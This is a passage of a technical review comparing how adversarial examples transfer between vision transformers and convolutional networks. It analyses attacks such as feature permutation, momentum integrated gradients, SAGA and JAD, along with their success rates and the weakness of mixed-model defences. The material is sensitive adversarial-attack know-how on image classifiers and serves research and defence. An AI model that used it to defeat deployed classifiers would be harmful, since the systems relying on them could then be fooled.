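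The hybrid also helps explain the reversal on CIFAR-100. Its asymmetry with the ResNets changes from +18 points on CIFAR-10 to −13 on CIFAR-100, changing sign as the ViTs' does. Its asymmetry with the BiT models stays strongly positive, at 54 and 42 points. The reversal is therefore tied to the ResNets, which had no pretraining, rather than to convolution in general or a property specific to pure transformers.

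### Sensitivity to high frequencies

Shao and colleagues included several of these networks in their tests of filtered perturbations. The table gives each model's accuracy when only the low or only the high frequencies of its own perturbation remain after filtering. T2T-ViT is a transformer that gradually merges neighbouring patches into tokens, which helps it learn local structure.

| Model | No attack | Low frequencies, budget 0.01 | High frequencies, budget 0.01 | High frequencies, budget 0.003 |
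|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-ViT hybrid | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% | 29.2% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% | 20.5% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2% | 77.7% | 8.2% | 31.1% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% | 32.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% | 24.4% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 17.1% |

At the larger budget, high-frequency perturbations defeat the hybrid, Mixer and ConvNeXt almost as thoroughly as the ResNet. At the smaller budget, all three fall between the ResNet and the ViT in vulnerability. Mixer and ConvNeXt both cut images into patches, so doing this does not make a network insensitive to high frequencies. Shao's group concludes that blocks that help a transformer learn local structure improve its accuracy on ordinary images but make it more vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations.

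In the frequency table, the unfiltered results for Mixer and ConvNeXt match the study's AutoAttack results, not its PGD results. At a budget of 0.001, for example, ConvNeXt-S has an accuracy of 15.9% in the frequency table and under AutoAttack, but 42.4% under PGD. The filtered perturbations for these two models may therefore come from a stronger attack than the others, so their entries need some caution. The hybrid's unfiltered results match PGD, so this problem does not affect it.

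The hybrid is the most informative case because it is nearly as sensitive to high frequencies as a ResNet, yet CNNs did not fool it easily in the CIFAR-10 tests. This counts against the idea that sensitivity to high frequencies is enough to make a CNN's perturbations transfer. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different datasets and separately trained hybrids, and the filtered perturbations were generated on the hybrid itself, not on a CNN. Mixer fits the frequency argument better, since it is both more sensitive to high frequencies than a ViT and easier for a ResNet to fool.

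### Swin and other mixed designs

Swin, the transformer with local attention windows, also shrinks its grid of tokens in stages, as a CNN does. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, PGD examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled Swin-B 14.0% of the time, closer to the rate at which they fooled ResNet-50 (10.2%) than DeiT-B/16 (29.5%). Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled Swin-B only 2.9% of the time, so Swin-B is hard to fool with examples from either family.

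Swin-B also appears to be a weak source. Its PGD adversarial examples fooled an average of 2.7 of the benchmark's 18 models, compared with 4.2 for ResNet-50 and 5.1 for ViT-B/16. The choice of targets exaggerates the difference, because the 18 include six ViTs and DeiTs and many networks built from CNNs, but no Swin other than Swin-B. Still, the result is no evidence that attention alone makes a model a strong source.

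Work from 2025 adds more targets. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) reports attacks from ResNet-18 and ViT-B against models protected by a purification defence, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification. These are its rates for DIM:

| Source | ResNet-18 target | ViT-B target | PiT-B target | Visformer-S target | Swin-T target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
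| ResNet-18 | – | 19.5% | 25.8% | 30.4% | 34.7% |
| ViT-B | 52.5% | – | 34.4% | 35.4% | 39.0% |

ResNet-18 fools PiT, Visformer and Swin-T more often than it fools the plain ViT. PiT's pooling layers, Visformer's convolution and Swin's local windows all resemble parts of a CNN, so the result fits the idea that CNN-like structure makes a transformer easier for a CNN to fool. Swin-T is the easiest of the four to fool here, but in the earlier tests Swin-B was about as hard for ResNet-50 to fool as a plain ViT. Model size may explain some of this difference, as Swin-T has 28 million parameters and Swin-B has 88 million. The defence may also have affected the models differently.

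*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) tested attacks that combine several source models. Of the 17 target models, Swin-B had the lowest attack success rate under three of the four existing attacks. Under the simplest attack, the rate was 9.9% for Swin-B, 16.0% for ViT-B and 22.7% for ResNet-50. Visformer and LeViT, which combine convolution with attention, had rates of 17.2% and 17.9%, below the CNN average of 27.6%. Including convolution therefore did not make these transformers as easy to fool as the average CNN. Because the attacks combine source models, the results cannot be used to compare transfer from CNNs to transformers with transfer in the opposite direction.

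Swin's resistance has limits, at least in its smaller version, Swin-T. The attack proposed in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* fooled Swin-T 93.5% of the time.

### Which explanations gain support

Comparisons with Mixer help show how much of the family gap is specific to CNNs and ViTs. Using the corrected averages above, the gap is 58 points between ViTs and ResNets, 49 between ViTs and Mixers, and 50 between Mixers and ResNets. Most of the gap therefore appears between any two of these designs, including ViTs and Mixers, which share a patch grid. A conflict specific to convolution and attention could explain only about nine of the 58 points.

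Training may account for some of the rest. In Benz and colleagues' study, two ViTs or two Mixers share a training recipe as well as a design, which raises transfer within the family. Yu and colleagues found low transfer from ViT-B/16 to the differently trained DeiT-B/16. That finding and the hybrid's results on CIFAR-100 also suggest that training affects transfer.

Attention explains less of the asymmetry than comparing only CNNs and ViTs suggests. It could help protect a ViT from a CNN's perturbations, which would explain why Mixer, which has no attention, is an easier target. But it doesn't explain why adversarial examples made on ViTs transfer well to CNNs, because those made on Mixers transfer nearly as well. The frequency argument fits the results for Mixer as a target but not those for the hybrid, so it can be at most part of the explanation.

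ConvNeXt would provide a clearer test than MLP-Mixer or hybrid networks. Researchers could train a ResNet, a ConvNeXt and a ViT with the same data and training recipe, then measure transfer in both directions between every pair. If adversarial examples made on the ConvNeXt fooled the ResNet much more often than the reverse, design choices such as patches or activation functions could produce the asymmetry without attention. State-space vision models, which pass information along a sequence of patches without attention, would allow a similar test outside the convolutional family.

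## Whether the asymmetry survives stronger attacks

Stronger attacks raise transfer in both directions. When researchers apply the same strong attack to a transformer and a CNN, adversarial examples still usually transfer better from the transformer, by about 8 to 30 points in the studies below. When they instead use the attack that works best on each source model, the result depends on which attacks they allow, and in one large benchmark examples from the CNN can transfer better.

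### Two fair comparisons

Attacks designed for ViTs widen the asymmetry if the CNN is still attacked with plain MIM. A fair test has to improve both sides. Let r_a(V → C) be the transfer rate from a ViT to a CNN under attack a. There are two reasonable ways to compare the directions:

$$D_{\text{same}}(a) = r_a(V \to C) - r_a(C \to V)$$

$$D_{\text{best}} = \max_{a \in A_V} r_a(V \to C) - \max_{b \in A_C} r_b(C \to V)$$

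One comparison uses the same attack in both directions. Another uses the best attack from a set suited to ViTs (A_V) and the best from a set suited to CNNs (A_C). Both comparisons require the same two models, perturbation budget, images and number of gradient computations in each direction.

A comparison that uses a single attack can mislead because the attack may happen to suit one architecture, even if it was meant to be general. Comparing the best attack for each family avoids this but favours whichever family has received more research, because the best of 80 attacks will tend to beat the best of ten. Researchers should also choose the best attack on one set of images and measure it on another, or its measured success rate will partly reflect luck.

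### Shuffling a CNN's feature maps

Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, try to make a CNN's adversarial examples transfer better to other architectures. They argue that these examples fail on ViTs because the CNN pays too little attention to relations between distant parts of the image. To address this, they rearrange values inside the CNN while the attack computes its gradients.

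A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, one for each channel, and each map is a grid of numbers. If X_k is the map of channel k, C is the number of channels and π is a rearrangement of the grid positions, the attack replaces X_k with

$$P(X_k) = \begin{cases} \pi X_k & \text{if } k \le \gamma C \\ X_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The setting γ is the share of channels the attack may rearrange, and p is the probability that it rearranges them at a given step. When it does, the next layer receives some values from the wrong places, and backpropagation carries the gradient back to where those values came from. The operation adds no parameters and almost no computing time.

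There are two versions. The random version shuffles all positions in a map, so a value can end up anywhere in the image. The neighbour version swaps each value with one of the four next to it. Wu and Luo attacked ResNet-50 on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using 50 steps and a budget of 8/255, and tested the altered photographs on 14 other models. The table gives average success rates when they added each version to MIM.

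| Attack on ResNet-50 | Seven CNNs | Four transformers | Three MLP networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 44.2% | 6.8% | 11.3% |
| MIM with random shuffling | 58.5% | 17.9% | 21.9% |
| MIM with neighbour swaps | 64.9% | 28.6% | 33.9% |

Adding neighbour swaps to MIM raises its success rate on ViT-B from 6.82% to 27.95%, and on the CNN DenseNet121 from 58.62% to 80.05%. MIM alone fools DenseNet121 8.6 times as often as ViT-B, and with the swaps it does so 2.9 times as often. But the difference in success rates stays at about 52 percentage points, because both rates rise by about 21 points.

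Whether the attack helps more against ViTs depends on how the gain is measured. It adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate on both targets, but it multiplies the odds of success by 5.3 for ViT-B and by 2.8 for DenseNet121.

### Whether long-range relations explain the gain

Wu and Luo credit the improvement on ViTs to long-range relations, but the neighbour swaps don't fit this explanation well. They apply the swaps after the second block of ResNet-50, where neighbouring grid positions are only four pixels apart in the photograph. Each position already draws on an area about 30 pixels wide, so a swap barely widens that area. Random shuffling can connect opposite corners, yet when added to MIM it does worse than the swaps against every one of the 14 models except Inception-v3.

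This comparison is confounded because the two versions also differ in other settings. The neighbour version rearranges 30% of the channels on average, after the second block, while the random version rearranges 6%, after the fifth. In further tests, the neighbour version worked well over a wide range of settings, but the random version worked well only when it rearranged few channels in deeper layers. Perhaps long-range connections do help, but random shuffling destroys too much of the image's structure for the attack to benefit.

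A simpler explanation is that any random variation inside the source model keeps the perturbation from depending on that model's details. Wu and Luo give this as one reason for the gains against other CNNs. A useful control would disturb the feature maps by the same amount without moving anything.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes an attack of roughly this kind, FAUG, which adds random noise to the feature maps of ResNet-50. Compared with MIM, it raises the success rate from 14.5% to 26.1% on a ViT, and from an average of 49.6% to 64.1% on three CNNs. The odds of success roughly double in both cases. If noise alone helps about equally against both kinds of target, position may partly explain why neighbour swaps raise the odds more against ViTs. This is only a hint, because the two studies used different budgets and numbers of steps.

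Wu and Luo tested only ResNet-50 as a source, so their results do not measure the asymmetry. They do show that stronger attacks can make adversarial examples from a CNN transfer much better than ordinary attacks do. The self-ensemble and token refinement attacks showed the same for ViTs.

### The same attack in both directions

Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, proposed momentum integrated gradients (MIG) in 2023, and Awad and colleagues later used it on both architectures. The attack replaces the gradient at the current image x with an average along a path from a black image b. If f is the model's output for the true class, the integrated gradient for pixel value i is

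$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \xi(x - b))}{\partial x_i}\, d\xi$$

Here ξ runs from 0 at the black image to 1 at x. In practice the attack averages the gradients at 20 points along the path, then accumulates the results over 25 steps as MIM does. Each step takes about 20 times as much computation as a step of MIM.

Ma and colleagues attribute the better transfer to implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input also have the same integrated gradients, however different they are inside. This cannot explain the advantage over ordinary attacks, because the ordinary gradient with respect to the image also depends only on how the output changes with the input, and so has the same property. A CNN and a ViT also do not give the same outputs for every input. A likelier reason is that averaging along the path removes irregularities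 specific to the source model.

The adversarial examples came from three DeiT models and three CNNs (VGG-19, MNAS and Inception-v4), with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and were tested on three other CNNs and five other transformers. Transfer from CNNs to transformers was therefore measured on different models than transfer from transformers to CNNs, but the large number of pairs makes it less likely that one unusual model accounts for the result.

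A second study, *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), allows a stricter comparison. It tested several existing attacks at the same budget, with some models serving as both source and target. One attack, SSA, rescales the image's frequencies at random before each gradient computation. Another, L2T, learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. SSA was weaker than L2T for every pair below.

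The first three rows of the table are averages from the MIG study. The others are from *Latent Danger Zone*. The asymmetry is in percentage points, calculated from the unrounded rates.

| Models | Attack | Transformer to CNN | CNN to transformer | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over all pairs | PGD | 24.9% | 11.8% | +13.2 |
| Averages over all pairs | MIM | 50.9% | 26.3% | +24.6 |
| Averages over all pairs | MIG | 76.3% | 56.9% | +19.4 |
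| DeiT-B and DenseNet121 | SSA | 68.9% | 58.6% | +10.2 |
| DeiT-B and DenseNet121 | L2T | 91.4% | 74.4% | +17.0 |
| ViT-S and DenseNet121 | SSA | 54.9% | 59.3% | −4.4 |
| ViT-S and DenseNet121 | L2T | 87.3% | 76.8% | +10.5 |

MIG more than doubles MIM's success rate from CNNs to transformers, but the asymmetry falls only from 24.6 to 19.4 percentage points because MIG also raises the success rate from transformers to CNNs. The asymmetry changes even less when measured as an odds ratio. The odds of success from transformer to CNN are 2.5 times the odds in the opposite direction with PGD, 2.9 times with MIM and 2.4 times with MIG.

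The stronger attack changes how the asymmetry divides between sources and targets. With MIM, the transformers' advantage as sources (S) accounts for 22.5 points and the CNNs' weakness as targets (T) for 2.2. With MIG, the figures are 11.0 and 8.4. The simplest explanation is that ordinary attacks exploited CNN sources less fully than transformer sources. But MIG examples made on a DeiT already fool transformers 87% of the time, so that rate had less room to rise, which alone would lower S.

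The gains from MIG also look smaller in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where MIG on ResNet-50 fools the ViT 24.8% of the time, compared with 14.5% for MIM. They used ten steps instead of 25 and a different source model, and either could explain the difference.

In the two rows for ViT-S, the direction of the asymmetry depends on the attack. With SSA, DenseNet121 is a slightly better source than ViT-S. Replacing SSA with L2T raises transfer from ViT-S to DenseNet121 by 32 points but transfer in the opposite direction by only 18, which restores the usual order, with the transformer as the better source. Two other attacks in the study, SIA and MuMoDIG, also give the usual order for both pairs, with asymmetries of 12 and 8 points for ViT-S and 30 and 15 points for DeiT-B. SSA may suit CNN sources better than transformer sources.

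Some other results in *Latent Danger Zone* may be unreliable. Five of the six SIA rates for VGG-16 are identical to those for ResNet-50, probably because of a copying error. The success rates of the study's own attack from ResNet-50 are all whole multiples of 1/38, so they may come from as few as 38 images. The table above uses neither source.

### Rates near 100%

A strong enough attack can hide the asymmetry. If both transfer rates are at least 95%, they cannot differ by more than 5 percentage points, even if one target is much harder to fool than the other.

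OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, computes gradients on many transformed and randomly disturbed versions of the image. With ResNet-50 as the source, it fools three CNNs (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) 98.7% of the time on average and the ViT 90.6% of the time. The corresponding rates for MIM are 49.6% and 14.5%. The difference between the CNNs and the ViT is therefore 35 percentage points with MIM but only 8 with OPS, so the ViT appears to have lost most of its resistance.

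The gap looks wider with OPS than with MIM when measured by failures. With OPS, 1.3% of the adversarial examples fail against the CNNs and 9.4% fail against the ViT, about seven times as many. With MIM, the ViT had only 1.7 times as many failures. The odds of fooling the CNNs relative to the ViT also grow slightly, from 5.8 times as high with MIM to 7.9 times with OPS. No single scale is the correct one, but when success rates are close to 100%, a small difference between them is weak evidence that two models are equally easy to fool.

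When an attack fools both families on nearly every image, a harder task can reveal a difference in their vulnerability. *Latent Danger Zone* introduces an attack called JAD, which fools three CNNs on 98% to 100% of ImageNet images and three transformers on 95% to 97%. When the attack has to make the model predict a specific wrong class, its success rate stays near 94% for the CNNs but falls to between 47% and 57% for the transformers.

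Researchers can avoid the ceiling by lowering the perturbation budget until the transfer rates are well below 100%. Better still, they could measure, for each direction, the smallest budget at which half of the adversarial examples transfer. Unlike a transfer rate, that budget does not reach a limit as the attack improves.

### The best attack for each source

The benchmark comes closest to the second fair comparison, but about 80 of its single-source attacks use ResNet-50 or another CNN as the source, and ten use the ViT. It runs none of them in both directions.

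The usual order reverses when each source model uses its best attack. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with OPS fool the ViT 90.6% of the time, while those made on the ViT with LL2S fool ResNet-50 76.8% of the time. The asymmetry is then −13.8 points, compared with +62.3 when ResNet-50 uses plain MIM and the ViT still uses LL2S.

This result is also unfair, because the benchmark does not test OPS on a ViT. OPS transforms the input image and does not depend on convolution, so it should work on a ViT too, and it might raise transfer from the ViT to ResNet-50 well above 76.8%. Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks of different types can mislead, since an attacker can often combine them. They add that many recent attacks gain their strength by computing more gradients, and they recommend that researchers report how much computation an attack uses.

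The two directions are almost level when the comparison is limited to attacks that alter the source model or its gradients. The best such attack on ResNet-50, DRA, fools the ViT 75.3% of the time, 1.5 points less than LL2S achieves in the other direction. However, DRA fine-tunes ResNet-50 before attacking it, whereas LL2S leaves the ViT's weights unchanged. Mild adversarial training also made ResNet-50 a much better source against a ViT, so DRA may change the features that the CNN uses as well as the attack.

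If neither attack may change the weights, the usual asymmetry returns. LLTA adjusts the input image and the gradients through ResNet-50's shortcut connections, neither of which requires training. It fools the ViT 45.7% of the time, which leaves an asymmetry of 31.1 percentage points.

A single ResNet-50 can produce perturbations that fool a ViT nine times out of ten, so CNNs are not inherently poor sources against ViTs. These results do not settle the direction of the asymmetry, because the measured gap ranges from −14 to +62 points depending on the choice of attacks. Running OPS, MEF (the best gradient-based attack) and L2T with the benchmark's ViT as the source would supply most of the missing ViT-to-CNN results.

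Transfer also depends on the source network's weights. Wang and colleagues recommend newer versions of the standard ResNet weights, which they say were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. Two studies that report results for "ResNet-50" may therefore have used networks that behave differently as sources and as targets.

### Blending the gradients of both families

An attacker who expects both kinds of target can use more than one source model. Mahmood and colleagues asked whether a defender could benefit from combining a ViT with a BiT model. An adversarial image made on one often fails to fool the other, so the pair might resist more attacks than either model alone.

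To test the defence, they built the self-attention blended gradient attack (SAGA), which uses the gradients of every model in the combination. With K as the set of CNNs, V as the set of ViTs and ε_s as the step size, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(G(x_t))$$

$$G(x) = \sum_{k \in K} \alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x} + \sum_{v \in V} \alpha_v\, \varphi_v \odot \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x}$$

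L is each model's loss, and the weights α set how much each model counts. Without them, a model with much larger gradients than the others could determine the sign of the sum alone. The factor φ_v is an attention map, which estimates how strongly each part of the image influences the ViT's decision through all its layers. Multiplying the ViT's gradient by this map concentrates its share of the attack on the parts it attends to.

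SAGA succeeded against the ViT and BiT pair on 74.0% of images for CIFAR-10, 84.4% for CIFAR-100 and 91.8% for ImageNet. The pair is still somewhat harder to fool than either model alone. On CIFAR-10, PGD with full access to a single model reduced accuracy to 1.2% for ViT-L-16 and 0% for the BiT models. The higher success on ImageNet may be due to the larger perturbations allowed (0.062 instead of 0.031) and the larger images.

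### Why low transfer did not protect the pair

Low transfer means that a change which raises one model's loss does little to the other's. It does not mean that the change protects the other model. A simple calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose that the two gradients have the same scale, that their entries are normally distributed, and that ρ is the correlation between them. For small steps, an attack on the first model raises the second model's loss by a fraction ρ of what a direct attack on the second would achieve. An attack on the sum of the gradients raises each loss by the fraction

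$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}}$$

If the two models' gradients are unrelated (ρ = 0), a single-source attack has no effect on the other model, but the blended attack raises both losses at 71% of the full rate. This is possible because an image has so many pixel values that one perturbation can raise both losses. The pair would be safe from the blended attack only if the gradients opposed each other (ρ close to −1), so that fooling one model made the other more certain of the right answer.

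A loss of 29% matters little at these budgets. On ImageNet, 71% of 0.062 is about 0.044, and Shao and colleagues found that PGD with a budget of 0.01 brought both a ViT and a ResNet below 1% accuracy. The calculation explains why the blended attack is possible but doesn't predict its success rate, because real gradients change from step to step and aren't normally distributed.

The correlation ρ in this calculation is the same in both directions, so for small steps each model's perturbation has the same relative effect on the other. Unrelated gradients could therefore explain the family gap but not the asymmetry, which must come from something else, such as how far each model's loss must rise before its prediction changes, or how the gradients change over many steps.

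### Protection against attackers without access

The defence did better when the attacker could not see the models' gradients. Mahmood and colleagues tested the combination of ViT and BiT against one transfer attack and one attack based on repeated queries. They report unprecedented robustness with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. This fits their transfer results, because a single network that imitates the defence will usually resemble one member of the pair more than the other.

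That protection depends on the attacker using one family at a time. Ma and colleagues ran MIG on two source models together by combining their logits, the class scores before the final softmax. The table gives average success rates on three CNNs and four transformers, none of which was a source.

| Source models | CNN targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| DeiT-S | 77.7% | 93.2% |
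| VGG-19 and MNAS | 91.0% | 67.4% |
| DeiT-T and DeiT-S | 84.0% | 95.2% |
| VGG-19 and DeiT-S | 90.1% | 92.2% |

The mixed pair fools CNNs almost as often as the two CNNs do, and transformers almost as often as the two DeiTs do. Its success rate is only 1 to 3 points lower in each case, even though the two families share the budget. We would expect this if their gradients seldom oppose each other.

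Combining the models at every step of the attack works better than averaging finished perturbations. When Ma and colleagues made one perturbation on each model and averaged them, success fell to 73.8% on the CNNs and 87.6% on the transformers, below DeiT-S alone. Wherever the two perturbations push a pixel value in opposite directions, averaging cancels them and leaves part of the perturbation budget unused. Combining the models at every step lets the attack find changes that work on both.

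Their detailed results allow a rough test of the mixed defence. The perturbations made on VGG-19 and DeiT-S fooled a BiT model 92.5% of the time and ViT-L 84.6% of the time. Even if the failures never fell on the same images, both models must have been wrong on at least

$$92.5\% + 84.6\% - 100\% = 77.1\%$$

of them. The attacker needed no access to either target, and the budget of 16/255 is almost the same as the one in the ImageNet tests of Mahmood and colleagues. Some of these errors may be ordinary ones, because the image selection required only the source models to be correct. Still, the result suggests that a ViT and a BiT model together offer little protection against an attacker who downloads one public model from each family.

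### More models and learned perturbations

Adding more source models from the same family helps less than adding one from the other family. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on four CNNs at once. The basic version averages the models' outputs and fools the ViT 32.2% of the time, about twice as often as MIM on ResNet-50 alone. The best version, MBA, attacks many slightly different copies of the source models and reaches 53.7%. OPS on a single ResNet-50 does much better than either, so how an attack uses its source models can matter more than how many it uses.

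Combining sources does not make every target equally easy, as Swin-B's resistance to most of the ensemble attacks described earlier shows.

JAD, the attack from *Latent Danger Zone*, instead learns to generate perturbations. Li, Wang and colleagues first attack VGG-16 and a ViT and record which regions of each image most influence each model. They merge these regions into one attention map and train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to concentrate its changes where the map's values are high. They call this training attention distillation because the generator learns from the attention of both models.

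On ImageNet, JAD typically needs a single query to fool a CNN or a transformer, but its results don't measure transfer from a single source. Its generator learns from both families, and the attack can query the target up to 1,000 times and keep the changes that work. The asymmetry table therefore omits JAD, although the study lists its results under individual source models.

It is also unclear whether the shared regions explain the attack's success. The attack uses attention maps only during training, and its changes can cover the whole image. When Li, Wang and colleagues limited the generator to a fixed quarter of the image during training, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 59.3%, compared with 80.9% for the whole image. The rate was highest, at 88.3%, when they began with the whole image and gradually reduced the area. Information about where both models are sensitive may help the generator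 learn, but the attack also benefits from changes elsewhere.

### Common weaknesses and unequal transfer

SAGA, the mixed MIG attack and JAD all show that some small perturbations fool both a CNN and a ViT. This counts against the idea that the two families have separate weaknesses, but we can infer little from it about whether transfer from a single source is equal in both directions.

Suppose that for one image, 100 possible perturbations fool the CNN, 50 fool the ViT, and 30 of these fool both. An attacker who knows only the CNN and picks one of its 100 perturbations at random has a 30% chance of fooling the ViT. An attacker who knows only the ViT and picks one of its 50 at random has a 60% chance of fooling the CNN. The chances differ because the 30 shared perturbations make up a larger part of the ViT's smaller set. An attacker who knows both models can choose one of the 30 and succeed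 every time.

A better attack can greatly raise transfer rates without any change in the models, because real attacks do not choose perturbations at random. An attack that favours perturbations that work on many models will more often pick the ones that work on both families, whichever family it starts from. The results of Ma and colleagues are consistent with this. Perturbations made using VGG-19 and DeiT-S together fool both families about 90% of the time. With the same attack and images, perturbations made using DeiT-S alone fool the CNNs 77.7% of the time, while those made using VGG-19 alone fool the transformers only 51.3% of the time.
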